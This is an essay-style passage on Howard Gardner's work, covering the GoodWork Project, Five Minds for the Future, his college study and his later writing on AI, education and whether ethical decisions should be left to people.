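*Good Work* (2001), which Gardner wrote with Csikszentmihalyi and Damon, compares the geneticists with the journalists. It argues that professionals can withstand market pressure if they keep in mind their profession's purpose, its standards and the kind of person they want to be. The team later settled on three tests for good work. It must be excellent, meaning skilled and up to date; engaging, meaning absorbing and meaningful to the worker; and ethical, meaning that it serves the wider good even when this goes against the worker's own interests. Smith's columns were excellent as writing but failed the ethical test. An accountant who keeps accurate, honest books but finds the work boring fails only the test of engagement.

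Gardner admits that nobody needed 1,200 interviews to arrive at this definition. It also combines the founders' specialties, which were intelligence for Gardner, motivation for Csikszentmihalyi and morality for Damon. He defends the process by saying that social scientists start with hunches and then collect data, and that engagement joined the list only near the end of the study. Even so, the three tests define good work, and the interviews couldn't have proved that definition right or wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, some people proposed empathy as a fourth test. Gardner hesitated because, although a nurse needs empathy for patients, a journalist's first duty is to get the story right.

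### Working through a dilemma

The GoodWork Project became The Good Project between 2006 and 2010, as it expanded to cover collaboration, trust and young people's behavior online, according to its *Our History*. It now produces lessons as well as research, and more than 100 educators around the world have helped develop and study the lessons. Its members teach a procedure called the five Ds for making difficult decisions. In Shelby Clark's *Diving into the 5Ds*, these are define, discuss and debate, deliberate, decide, and debrief.

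One of the project's real-life cases, *A Tale of Two Lawyers*, is about Joseph, a corporate lawyer who values personal loyalty above all. A bank offered him work on an acquisition if he kept it secret from others at his firm, because a colleague represented one of the bank's main competitors. Joseph took the job with the support of senior members of the firm. When his colleague asked him about it, he told her only part of the truth. She was furious when she learned the rest, and others at the firm became wary of him. Kirsten McHugh, in *Tackling Dilemmas at Work*, imagines how he might have handled it with the five Ds:

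1. Define. Joseph felt torn after his first meeting with the bank. He should have taken this as a sign that he faced a dilemma and slowed down.
2. Discuss and debate. He had pitched the new client to senior management when he could have asked for advice. In a real debate, one partner might have argued that clients are entitled to secrecy, and another that colleagues who discover a secret stop trusting the person who kept it.
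3. Deliberate. Joseph would then have thought alone about his duties to the client and to his colleague, and about what each choice would lead to.
4. Decide. Looking back, he says he would probably have asked the client for permission to talk openly with all his partners, and turned down the work if the client refused.
5. Debrief. Afterwards he could have reviewed the decision with the senior partners and perhaps with the colleague herself. In reality, most people he has told about it say he did the right thing, but McHugh wonders whether they are just consoling him.

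The order of the steps is a problem. The client had demanded secrecy, so Joseph couldn't discuss the offer freely until he had the client's permission, which he thinks of only at the fourth step. McHugh also points out that the discussion works only if the partners are willing to give advice that could cost the firm money. The procedure makes people stop and consult, which would probably have helped Joseph, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh a client's confidence against a colleague's trust. McHugh acknowledges this and promises only a better-considered choice.

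### Five minds

*Five Minds for the Future* is Gardner's advice on what schools and employers should cultivate. The American edition came out in 2007, though some references give 2006, and a short Spanish version had appeared in 2005. The book describes five kinds of mind:

- People with a disciplined mind have mastered the way of thinking of at least one academic subject, craft or profession, which takes up to ten years.
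- People with a synthesizing mind gather information from many sources, judge what matters and put it together in a way that makes sense to themselves and others.
- People with a creating mind ask new questions and find new answers, which experts in the field eventually come to accept.
- People with a respectful mind welcome differences between individuals and groups, and try to understand and work with others.
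- People with an ethical mind think about what their roles as workers and citizens require, and act on it even against their own interests.

These are goals, whereas the intelligences are supposed to be capacities that everyone already has. A mathematician and a dancer can both have disciplined minds while relying on different intelligences. Respect and ethics can conflict, as when a nurse who respects a senior surgeon has to report the surgeon's mistake. Correlated test scores don't count against this list, because Gardner is recommending what people should become.

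### The college study

In 2012 Gardner and Wendy Fischman, a longtime member of the GoodWork team, began studying what people think college is for. Over five years, their researchers visited ten American campuses, from highly selective liberal arts colleges to less selective state schools, and conducted more than 2,000 interviews. About half were with students, roughly fifty new and fifty about to graduate on each campus. The rest were with teachers, administrators, trustees, parents, recent graduates and job recruiters.

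Fischman and Gardner sorted the students' views into four "mental models". Inertial students had gone to college because it was the next thing to do, and transactional students wanted a degree and a job. Exploratory students wanted to try new subjects and activities, while transformational students expected college to change how they saw the world and themselves. The recruitment firm Intead (2022), citing the book, reports that 45 percent of the students were transactional. Teachers and administrators took the transformational view more often than students did, according to Fischman (2024). In the GoodWork Project's terms, the colleges were poorly aligned because students and staff differed on what college was for.

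Project Zero's summary reports that students cared most about their grades and resumes and, contrary to the picture in the media, weren't preoccupied with free speech, political correctness or even the cost of college. Many felt that they didn't belong. Among all participants, 44 percent ranked mental health as the most important problem on campus, one of the few things on which the different groups agreed. In an excerpt from their book, Gardner and Fischman (2022) report that students most often blamed academic pressure, and not only at selective colleges. The pandemic can't explain this result, because the interviews took place before it.

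The researchers also rated each student's "higher education capital", the ability to pay attention, analyze, reflect, make connections and communicate. Transactional students tended to score lower, according to a review in the Washington Independent Review of Books. That may well be because a narrow view of college limits what students learn, but the ratings came from the same interviews as the mental models, and a student who talks well about ideas is likely both to be rated highly and to sound exploratory. The new and graduating students were also different people, so the study could not show how anyone changed. In *The Real World of College* (2022), Fischman and Gardner argue that colleges have taken on too many missions and should put learning first.

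### Later books and honors

Gardner retired from teaching in 2019 but has continued to research and write. In his memoir, *A Synthesizing Mind* (2020), he argues that his own strength is putting together other people's findings, and that psychologists have barely studied this ability. His theory of multiple intelligences doesn't readily explain it. Teachers College Press published two collections of his papers in 2024. *The Essential Howard Gardner on Education* argues for teaching the major disciplines in depth and giving students several ways to understand them. *The Essential Howard Gardner on Mind* traces his argument for a broader view of the mind, from his early work on symbols and the arts to multiple intelligences and the synthesizing mind.

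Most of Gardner's main honors after the MacArthur Fellowship came from education. In 1990 he became the first American to win the University of Louisville's Grawemeyer Award in Education, which recognizes a single influential idea, for multiple intelligences. Spain's Prince of Asturias Foundation gave him its 2011 social sciences prize for the same theory. In 2015 he received the Brock International Prize in Education for contributions to educational practice. In 2020 the American Educational Research Association honored his research career with its award for Distinguished Contributions to Research in Education. The American Psychological Association also gave him its William James Award in 1987. He holds honorary degrees from 31 colleges and universities, in countries including Bulgaria, Chile, Israel and South Korea.

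## How did Gardner come to write about computers and AI?

Gardner published his first book about computers, *The Mind's New Science* (1985), two years after *Frames of Mind*. It is a history of cognitive science, which combines psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience to study the mind. In a 2025 post of the same title, he attributes the book to one of his few talents, spotting promising trends.

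### The computational paradox

In the 1985 book, Gardner described the computer as both a research tool and the field's main model of thinking. The model had helped psychologists answer the behaviorists, who considered talk of mental processes unscientific. He argued that if a machine could have goals, transform information and revise its behavior, people surely deserved to be described the same way.

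But a model precise enough to run on a computer can also be shown to be wrong. One of the book's examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. They do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as the postage on sealed envelopes, although the logic is the same. A program that applied the rules of logic would do equally well on both versions.

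In Gardner's view, researchers had discovered how much people differ from computers by modeling minds on them, and he called this the computational paradox. He thought cognitive scientists would eventually have to deal with emotion, culture and context, which most had left out to keep their models manageable.

Gardner mainly had in mind computers that followed explicit rules, one step at a time. In the 1980s researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (2026), Gardner says that these networks more closely resemble the way people recognize patterns. The paradox therefore applies less to today's large language models, which are neural networks trained largely on human writing.

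### Chess, Kurzweil and apps

Gardner also used the computer as a metaphor for his own theory. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, a reply to the psychologist Gary Marcus, he contrasts the old idea of one all-purpose computer in the head with his own idea of several, each suited to one kind of information.

He returned to real computers in *Intelligence Reframed* (1999). IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov two years earlier, which Gardner took as proof that a machine could be "smarter" than the cleverest person at something intellectuals had long prized. He added that people would still have to decide how to use such technology. In the same chapter he separated intelligence from morality, noting that eight of the fourteen men who planned the Final Solution had doctorates. He was writing about people, but if he is right, a machine could also become much more intelligent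 without becoming more moral.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, published this material on his website as *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2001). He had joined Gardner on May 15 of that year for a discussion in the series "Conversations with Howard Gardner". According to the site's notice, *Intelligence, Computer and Human* (2001), their subject was intelligence in computers and people.

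Gardner wrote *The App Generation* (2013), a book about phones, with Katie Davis, a former doctoral student of his who studies young people's use of technology. They distinguish between using apps to get routine tasks out of the way, which leaves time for something new, and depending on apps to decide what to do. For example, one person might use a map app to explore a strange city, while another can't get home without it. Davis and Gardner also compared teenagers' art and fiction from the early 1990s with work from about twenty years later. The art had become more sophisticated and the stories more conventional. The comparison can't show that apps caused either change, because smartphone apps became common only near the end of the period.

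In *Marshall McLuhan* (2025), Gardner asks the same question about AI. People could hand everything over to it, reject it, or decide case by case, perhaps letting it do their taxes but writing their own letters to their children. He expects people who hand everything over to gradually lose some of their abilities, and thinks those who choose carefully could benefit from AI and keep their own abilities.

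### What was new

In *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI* (2026), Gardner told Frederick Hess, director of education policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, that he owed his interest in AI to Anthea Roberts. Roberts, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, was intrigued by his description of himself as a synthesizing mind and showed him how well AI could help with synthesis. With her guidance, his team began using AI to code long interviews with students and graduates, labeling passages by theme in moments when the same work took a person many hours.

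He also told Hess that when he first presented multiple intelligences, it "never occurred" to him to consider how human and computer cognition were related. Taken broadly, this is hard to believe, because in *Frames of Mind* he suggested that an intelligence might be defined as a kind of computational system, and two years later he published a book comparing minds with computers. But in 1985 he treated the computer as a way to help psychologists understand people. He wasn't yet asking which of the intelligences a machine might have, or what children should learn if machines could do most of the thinking.

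He was asking this by 2023, when he told Pinker in the Mind Brain Behavior Initiative's public conversation that large language models "sort of explode curriculum as we know it". He doesn't say when he met Roberts, so her influence may have come before or after that remark. Her demonstration was personal for him because the machine was doing the kind of work he considered his own strength.

### Can a machine have intelligences?

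In *Chat GPT: First Musings* (2023), Gardner concedes almost at once that he finds it hard to imagine even a large team of educated people synthesizing better than ChatGPT or its successors. He pictures a "Howard Gardner ChatGPT" that works as he does, but better, and leaves readers to decide whether it is a dream or a nightmare.

He also writes that language models will soon master any part of an intelligence that people can specify clearly. He already considers this trivial for language, logic, music and space, but he is less sure about bodily skill and the understanding of people. A machine could have these too if an intelligence is only outward performance, but perhaps not if it includes the meanings that people convey to one another. He borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat, and suggests that perhaps only people can know, or care, what it is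 like to be a person. He wants schools to concentrate on this question, using Bruner's three questions about what makes us human.

A year later, in *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024), Gardner and his colleagues Shinri Furuzawa and Annie Stachura reviewed the list again. This time they also credited suitably trained systems, including robots, with bodily intelligence. They were more cautious about the personal intelligences. A program can respond like a person who understands you, just as an actor can feign misery without feeling any, but they thought it might be a category error to say that the program understands itself.

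Gardner's eight criteria from 1983 were no help with the wider question of whether a computer is intelligent, since software has no brain to injure and no evolutionary history. The three borrowed a method from Nelson Goodman, who had proposed "symptoms" of art. An object with most of the symptoms counts as art, and one with few or none doesn't. Gardner and colleagues propose six symptoms of intelligence:

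- solving, or trying to solve, problems that the species may face (they stretch "species" to include computer systems)
- making products that may benefit the individual or the group
- communicating information that matters for survival or thriving
- improving through practice, teaching or feedback
- training other members of the species
- showing awareness or consciousness

A judge decides whether a candidate meets each symptom easily, possibly or not at all, or whether nobody can tell. They conclude that many animals and computer systems qualify, and that whole plant species reasonably might. Goldenrod, for instance, releases chemicals that prompt neighboring plants to defend themselves against beetles. They find consciousness the hardest symptom to judge, and advise treating a computer's claim to have it with caution. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room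 giving sensible answers to questions in Chinese by following English instructions, without understanding any Chinese.

The list is more useful for widening the discussion than for settling it. It has no passing score, and if goldenrod and a language model can both pass, we learn little about either from the result. The essay also uses "artificial general intelligence" for future mixtures of AI and living tissue, which isn't the term's usual meaning. In his later essays, Gardner uses it for AI that is smarter than human beings.

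### Three minds out of five

Gardner revised his advice on the five minds in *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence* (July 2025). He now thinks AI appears better than people at the work of the disciplined, synthesizing and creating minds, and can equal or surpass any group of experts, including Nobel Prize winners. People can still do such work for pleasure, as they still play chess. He thinks the respectful and ethical minds should stay human, and that schools should give them more weight than the other three.

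The strongest evidence for his claim came sixteen months later, in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found the proof with a mathematician's guidance (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task from its own work, and that the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Gardner looks right about discipline and creation, at least in mathematics, but premature about synthesis, because judging which findings matter is a large part of what he means by it.

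Gardner still thinks everyone needs some academic learning. People need to know enough about how historians work to tell a sound account from a misleading one, and to be good at questioning an AI system. (He credits Roberts with the idea that students should now learn to ask questions, whereas Socratic teaching trained them to answer.) In *Education in the Second Quarter of the Twenty-First Century* (2025), he says researchers should find out how much history or biology people need to learn for this.

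In *Comments from Colleagues*, an exchange Gardner published with friends and colleagues, Mindy Kornhaber, an emerita professor at Penn State, distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. A language model can list the steps for flying a plane or evaluating an argument, but a person acquires the skill only by practicing, and most people use these models to avoid effort. Ellen Winner, a psychologist and Gardner's wife, wants all children to study subjects such as history, biology and a foreign language through grade 12. Susan Engel of Williams College doesn't think it matters much which disciplines they choose, as long as they study at least two in depth. Gardner replies that forcing young people to read Jane Austen can put them off for good.

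Kornhaber's objection is the most damaging, because it also applies to the minds Gardner wants to keep human. A doctor deciding whether to recommend a risky treatment needs to know how risky it is. If medical knowledge becomes optional, the doctor will have to rely on the AI's estimate of the risk, and the AI will have made much of the ethical decision.

The public argument was about a blunter statement that the Harvard Gazette reported in September 2025. Gardner said that by 2050 children would need only a few years of reading, writing, arithmetic and a little coding. He told Hess that every child should still master these basics in something like a school, with other children and skilled teachers. From about the age of ten, they should be free to follow their interests with the help of AI, peers and coaches. He still supports a few years of ordinary classrooms, and his clarification is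 mostly about what comes afterwards.

In *Genes, Jeans…and Jellybeans!* (2026), he describes how this might work. An AI tutor could start from a child's interest in jeans and lead to where cotton grows, how jeans have changed, what they cost and how war affects the supply. Children would not have to pursue every topic, but they could not drop out altogether. This is stricter than the approach in his 2025 essay, where everything beyond the basics was optional.

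Hess, who has argued that AI doesn't change what students need to know, objected that enthusiasts had made similar promises about radio, laptops and the internet, and that the results had always been disappointing. Gardner agreed about the past but was confident that this time is different. Hess also worried that children would spend even less time together. Gardner shared the worry and suggested groups like the Scouts or Sunday school. Finally, Hess said that a broad academic education is more valuable than ever. Gardner replied that he favors one too but that American schools have never achieved it, noting that more teenagers could once name the Three Stooges than the branches of government. That failure is a reason to teach differently, but it doesn't show that students can do without the knowledge.

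Gardner has kept returning to the list. On November 6, 2026, a new post appeared on his blog under the original title, *Five Minds for the Future*.

### Why leave ethics to people?

In the 2025 essay on the five minds, Gardner accepts that AI can give ethical guidance, sometimes wiser than almost anyone else's. But he objects to handing over the final decision completely, so a wiser AI wouldn't change his mind.

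Part of his case is a preference. He writes that human beings are the guardians of the planet and can't give up that role, and that if the planet is to be destroyed, people should be the ones to do it. Many readers will share the feeling, but calling people guardians assumes that the decisions belong to them, which is the point in dispute. A good guardian would also sometimes let someone wiser decide. And it is hard to see who would be better off if people destroyed the planet than if something else did.

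Gardner also makes arguments in several essays. In 2023 he pointed out that AI systems didn't evolve and don't fear nuclear war or a fatal virus as people do. That is a reason to be cautious about letting them decide whether to risk one. The argument is weaker for everyday dilemmas, where we often prefer a judge with nothing at stake. He also doubted that people would follow an AI's account of what is good, since they have so often ignored the Geneva Conventions and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But people wrote those documents, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

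*The Fate of our Species* also draws on Gardner's childhood to make an argument about how people become ethical. One snowy Saturday in December 1955, when he was twelve, he walked a dozen blocks to his family's temple in Scranton and found nobody there except the rabbi, Erwin Herman. Herman conducted the whole service, about 45 minutes, at the normal pace. When Gardner asked him why, he replied, "God does not count house." Religion later faded from Gardner's life, but he traces his strong sense of duty partly to that morning. He credits the Boy Scouts with teaching him to cooperate with all kinds of boys.

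He concludes that our social, ethical and moral lives "cannot and should not" be handed to any artificial entity, however wise, and he would like future secondary schools to resemble scout troops and religious gatherings. The stories make a good case that children learn duty and cooperation from other people, but they don't show that it's wrong for an adult to let an AI system settle a particular dilemma.

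Gardner's best argument for leaving ethical decisions to people may be one that he hasn't applied to AI. In his essay on education in the second quarter of the century, he says that people can truly grapple with ethical dilemmas only in a democracy, because in an autocracy those in power dictate the answer. People would be in much the same position if AI settled all their dilemmas, even if it always chose well, so the argument would hold however much AI improved. It doesn't settle how many decisions people can delegate before they lose something important, since patients who follow their doctor's advice are still free.

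### Skinner reconsidered

AI also made Gardner reconsider the psychology of his student years. He had cheered when the linguist Noam Chomsky and then Bruner attacked B. F. Skinner. Skinner, a neighbor, sometimes joined Gardner on walks with his young son and teased him that one day he would see through "all this cognitive baloney". In a September 2026 post, Gardner concedes that Skinner may have been at least partly right.

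Chomsky held that children learn grammar quickly because they are born with a special capacity for it. Language models have no such inborn capacity, yet they reach much the same conclusions as educated people after seeing enormous numbers of examples. Gardner takes this as support for Skinner's view that learning doesn't require special mental machinery. He answers the objection that children need far fewer examples by saying that their examples are better. Adults speak to small children in simplified, exaggerated "motherese", and in situations that make the meaning clear.

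Gardner still finds Skinner's teaching machines repellent. They rewarded a pupil for each correct answer before moving on to the next small step. But he thinks AI tutors increasingly resemble the best human teachers, because they hold a conversation, notice misconceptions and challenge them, and he uses Claude this way himself. He also expects a good AI therapist to be more effective than most human ones, though he would still rather see Erikson.

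Gardner printed Pinker's reply at the end of the post. Pinker agrees that language models show Skinner's idea of learning by association had some merit. But he says they aren't stimulus-response machines, because between the input and the output they build internal representations of what the words mean and how they relate. Skinner wanted psychologists to do without inner processes of this kind. AI tutors impress Pinker for the same reason, because they work from an understanding of the subject and of what the pupil has understood.

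He also doubts that motherese can close the gap in examples. Language models train on about 10 trillion words. A child hears very roughly 100 million by the early teens, or one word for every 100,000 that the model gets. Many cultures don't use most of the features of motherese, and many children learn to talk from other children. Pinker has the stronger argument. Language models show that a system without an inborn grammar can learn language from trillions of words, but Chomsky set out to explain how children learn it from far fewer.
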